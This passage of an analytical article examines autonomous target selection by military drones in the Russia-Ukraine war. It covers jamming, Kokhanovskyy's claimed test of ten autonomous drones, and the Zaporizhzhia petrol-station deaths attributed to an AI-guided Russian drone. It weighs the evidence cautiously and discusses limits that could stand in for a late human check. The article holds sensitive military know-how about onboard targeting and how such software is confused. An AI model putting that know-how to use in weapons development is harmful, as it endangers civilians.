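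Both weapons recognise targets by behaviour that is rare among civilian objects, such as transmitting or flying towards a ship. A target profile based on appearance is much less reliable in a town, because a pickup truck looks the same whether it carries ammunition or vegetables.

Drones that shoot down other drones are the closest modern equivalent of the ship's gun. An opinion piece on Ukraine in The Cipher Brief describes the Octopus interceptor as designed to work without a person approving each interception. Censor.NET's *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds* describes another interceptor, whose operator still picks the incoming drone and orders the attack. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said the interceptor automates 95 percent of the process. Both interceptors target aircraft with nobody aboard, so a recognition error is less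 likely to kill someone, though wreckage and missed shots can fall on people below.

### Why jamming favours onboard selection

Most small attack drones use radio to send video to a pilot and receive steering commands, and jamming can cut both. A long fibre-optic cable between drone and pilot avoids this, but it adds weight and shortens the flight. Another solution is to let software finish an attack that a person has started.

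*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study for CSIS (Bondar, 2026), describes the ordinary version of the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone. A human operator still chooses the target on the video. If the signal then fails, the software keeps steering towards the same object. It can follow the object because the object stands out from the background, but it does not recognise what the object is.

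An operator can select a drone's target remotely only if the link lasts until the target comes into view. If jamming covers the last few kilometres, the operator can't see the target in time to choose it. The drone can then go to a fixed location, turn back or select a target itself. Only the last option is likely to hit a target that is moving or whose exact position is unknown, so jamming pushes both sides towards onboard selection.

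Another Russian drone, the V2U, shows the change. Units that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems. Bondar reports that those from October and November had no means of communication, so there was no signal to jam. Beskrestnov expects jamming to spread across Russia as well, so that long-range drones on both sides will have to find targets by camera.

Weapons that select their target without an operator emerged quickly. As recently as June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator to identify targets or give other guidance. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* also found that Ukrainian systems typically did not find, select and attack targets entirely on their own.

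A drone without a link also can't receive late information from people. Soldiers may raise their hands, a family may stop beside the target, or headquarters may learn that the vehicles are its own. The drone's camera might record the first two, but that makes no difference unless developers have trained the software to recognise them and stop the attack.

Supporters of military AI reply that other weapons are worse. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* summarises their argument that an autonomous drone can reassess the scene just before impact, while an artillery shell can't. The comparison is fair if the drone's software checks for reasons to call off the strike. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two, while a drone may fly for half an hour after anyone last looked at the target area. If a customer reaches a petrol station every ten minutes on average,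 the chance of a new arrival is about 10 percent in one minute and 95 percent in half an hour.

### The ten Ukrainian drones

According to a report published on 10 June 2026, Ukraine sent ten drones to find and kill Russian soldiers without human involvement. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town in eastern Ukraine, in mid-2024. The only source for the claim is the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and Ukraine's government has not confirmed it.

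Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about the test at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. He said there was no connection to the drones and no video from them, and that "everything it sees will be killed". Piloted drones later flew over and found what he called "a couple of soldiers, one truck", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

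Nobody watched the attacks, so the deaths are inferred from what was on the ground afterwards, in an area where artillery and piloted drones were also killing people. Kokhanovskyy sells this kind of technology and benefits from a reputation for making it work. He may still be telling the truth, since he has also admitted to something many people find appalling, but no wreckage, software or flight record from the test is public.

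There is also no account of what the other drones hit. If the ten destroyed one truck and killed two soldiers, most either missed, found nothing or attacked something that wasn't seen on the later flights. One academic who spoke to New Scientist thought the test must have shown that keeping humans in the loop is more effective.

If "everything it sees" is accurate, the target profile barely distinguished between people, and protection for anyone other than the intended targets depended on the choice of area. Few civilians were near the front line, but wounded and surrendering soldiers, whom the law also protects, may well have been. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukraine bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, and that officials at the event said the government was talking with companies about whether to relax the rules.

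In 2021 a UN panel reported that in 2020 forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link. The panel did not say whether the drones had killed anyone, so it is hard to establish that they carried out the first autonomous killings, as some headlines claimed.

### The Zaporizhzhia petrol station

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. A New York Times investigation published on 24 August reported that an experimental AI system had guided the drone. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators.

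They believe that operators sent the drone to this petrol station and that, once it arrived, its software was meant to choose the exact point of attack, probably the propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to get round a nearby building and never reached the tanks.

The physical evidence is stronger for some parts of this account than for others:

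| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia computers, photographed in two other drones that had not exploded | Russia is putting computers capable of image recognition into such drones | What the fatal drone's software did |
| No antennas, and no radio signals from a group of about six drones | Nobody was steering them by radio | Whether they chose targets or flew to fixed points |
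| Stored images of the terrain | The drone could find its way by camera | Whether it also chose its target that way |
| Code that, according to the experts, listed kinds of target | Developers had trained the software to recognise and attack certain objects | Whether it had recognised one before the crash |

The newspaper's photographs do not show the drone that killed the three people. Ukrainian officials say they could read the data on the computer from the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia because it was not encrypted, but outsiders have not published their own analysis of the code. In July, TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* noted that no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed which chip a recovered Molniya contained. Nvidia has since identified its product in the newspaper's photographs, which confirms the make of the computer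 but nothing about its software. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) points out that Nvidia doesn't sell the module in Russia, but that resellers can supply it.

The evidence makes it likely that the drone could select a target, and fairly likely that it was trying to. It doesn't show that the software had chosen a target when the drone hit, because a drone on a fixed course to the petrol station could have hit the same wall. A record of what the software detected in the drone's last seconds, if one exists, would settle the question. Russia has not publicly confirmed that the drone used autonomous targeting.

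The Insider quotes Kateryna Bondar calling the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Rzeczpospolita reports more cautiously that it would be the first if the findings hold. Bondar's April study had already linked the V2U to civilian casualties. It describes seven V2Us that left their planned route in May 2025, circled over vehicles and civilians, and attacked. These accounts may be compatible, because casualties include the injured. V2Us captured a month later still had modems, so an operator may have played some part in the May attack.

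A weapon's visible behaviour is weak evidence that it is autonomous. A Russian manufacturer said that its Lancet drones had hit fast Ukrainian boats, and some reports attributed the hits to the drones' AI. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the last part of the flight looked more like human piloting.

#### Whose mistake it was

Even if the software worked as the investigators think, people chose the petrol station and decided to train the software on propane tanks, which are normally civilian objects. A petrol station can become a lawful target if it supplies an army, but the public evidence doesn't show that this one did. The deaths are poor evidence that software fails to distinguish soldiers from civilians, because nobody seems to have set it to detect soldiers.

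A pilot watching the video might have seen Bubynets, who tried to run as the drone came towards her. Markus Reisner, an Austrian colonel quoted in 24ur's *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, says that a pilot can hesitate at the last moment and that an algorithm has no equivalent. Removing the pilot therefore removes a safeguard, but only if the pilot would want to spare civilians. In 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone operators had deliberately killed civilians in and around Kherson, with the victims in view on their screens.

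Ukraine says that Russia has been testing such drones around Zaporizhzhia since May. Residents now hang plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the software. An army can use the same trick to make its trucks look civilian. The other side may then loosen its drones' target profile, which would put real civilian trucks in more danger.

Ukraine is also testing such weapons. Fedorov, the former defence minister, said that Ukrainian systems that select targets independently had been tried against fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and that no civilians had died. Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026) reports that Ukrainian soldiers said in October that people still decide whether to attack. The soldiers may have been describing normal practice, to which the Crimea tests were an exception.

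### The military case for onboard selection

Drone pilots are themselves targets. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a single week, and that front-line units often have only 50 to 60 percent of the soldiers they should. These losses and shortages are a strong reason to move pilots away from the front, but pilots could still control drones from a safe distance over a long-range link. Ukraine aims in the near term to let them fly from anywhere in the country. Their safety requires drones to select targets on their own mainly where jamming makes such links unreliable.

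A second argument for letting software choose targets is efficiency. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* quotes Bondar's finding that drones with AI often need one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine. Most of these systems seem to have steered towards a target that a person had chosen, so the finding is good evidence for AI guidance but little evidence for letting software choose.

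The argument that an operator would be too slow is convincing for defence against missiles and large drone attacks, but much weaker for an attack on a fuel depot, because the depot can't move and an operator has time to decide.

Finally, self-targeting drones might make fewer mistakes than human pilots. Developers claim they can be more precise, but a drone can select the wrong object and hit it precisely. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has published how often its autonomous drones attack the wrong target, and they may not know. A successful attack destroys the drone, and no video survives if the drone had no link to transmit it. Investigators mostly recover drones that failed to explode, so they have the least evidence about successful attacks, which they most want to study.

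The missing figures matter more when many drones are in use. Beskrestnov worries most that Russia is putting AI on its cheapest drone along the whole front. In September 2025, Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 drones of one Molniya model. If that many drones each selected and attacked an object, and 5 percent of the selections were wrong, 110 attacks a month would be mistaken.

### Which limits can replace a late human check

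Limits set before launch can replace a person's last look only if they deal with the problems that person might have noticed:

| What a late check might reveal | What can replace it | Where the replacement fails |
|---|---|---|
| The object only resembles a target | A profile that few civilian objects fit, used where few of those are present | Towns, common vehicles, disguised targets |
| Civilians have arrived | A short search in a place staff have just checked and people seldom visit | Roads, markets, petrol stations |
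| A soldier is surrendering, or a man with a rifle is a farmer | Not using the weapon against people | Vehicles and buildings with people in them |
| The target was never military | A thorough check of the site before launch | Old or mistaken records |

Limits on place help the most, because they reduce both lookalikes and new arrivals. A time limit is useful only if little changes in that time, so 30 minutes may be reasonable over open sea but reckless at a petrol station. A narrow target profile helps if it describes something civilians don't have. The first three rows show why the ship's gun and, in a suitable area, the Harpy don't need an operator to approve each target, while a camera-guided drone looking for trucks in a town does.

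The Zaporizhzhia attack appears to have had tight limits. The operators picked one petrol station, the software was probably looking for one kind of object there, and the search would have taken moments. Three civilians died because the operators had confined the attack to a place full of civilians. Limits make it easier to predict what a weapon will attack, but somebody still has to establish beforehand that everything the software is likely to select is a lawful target.

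They must also stay in force after launch. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* warns that software that keeps learning in use may stop behaving as it did in tests. As far as anyone has reported, neither the ten Ukrainian drones nor the one in Zaporizhzhia used such software. A military can avoid the problem by freezing the software before each mission and testing every new version.

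The safer default is to abandon the attack when the match is doubtful or the link fails before a person has chosen a target. Jamming will then waste some drones that might have hit real targets, which is a serious loss for an army short of soldiers. A ship's crew can reasonably choose the opposite default against missiles about to hit the ship. But the base-rate example suggests that a weapon that attacks trucks near a village when in doubt will often kill the wrong people and waste the drone.

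The weapon usually destroys itself, so a force also needs to keep a copy of the profile, cutoff, area and time limit it loaded, with the name of the person who approved them. Investigators could then work out after a mistaken attack whether the weapon had exceeded its limits or someone had set the wrong ones.
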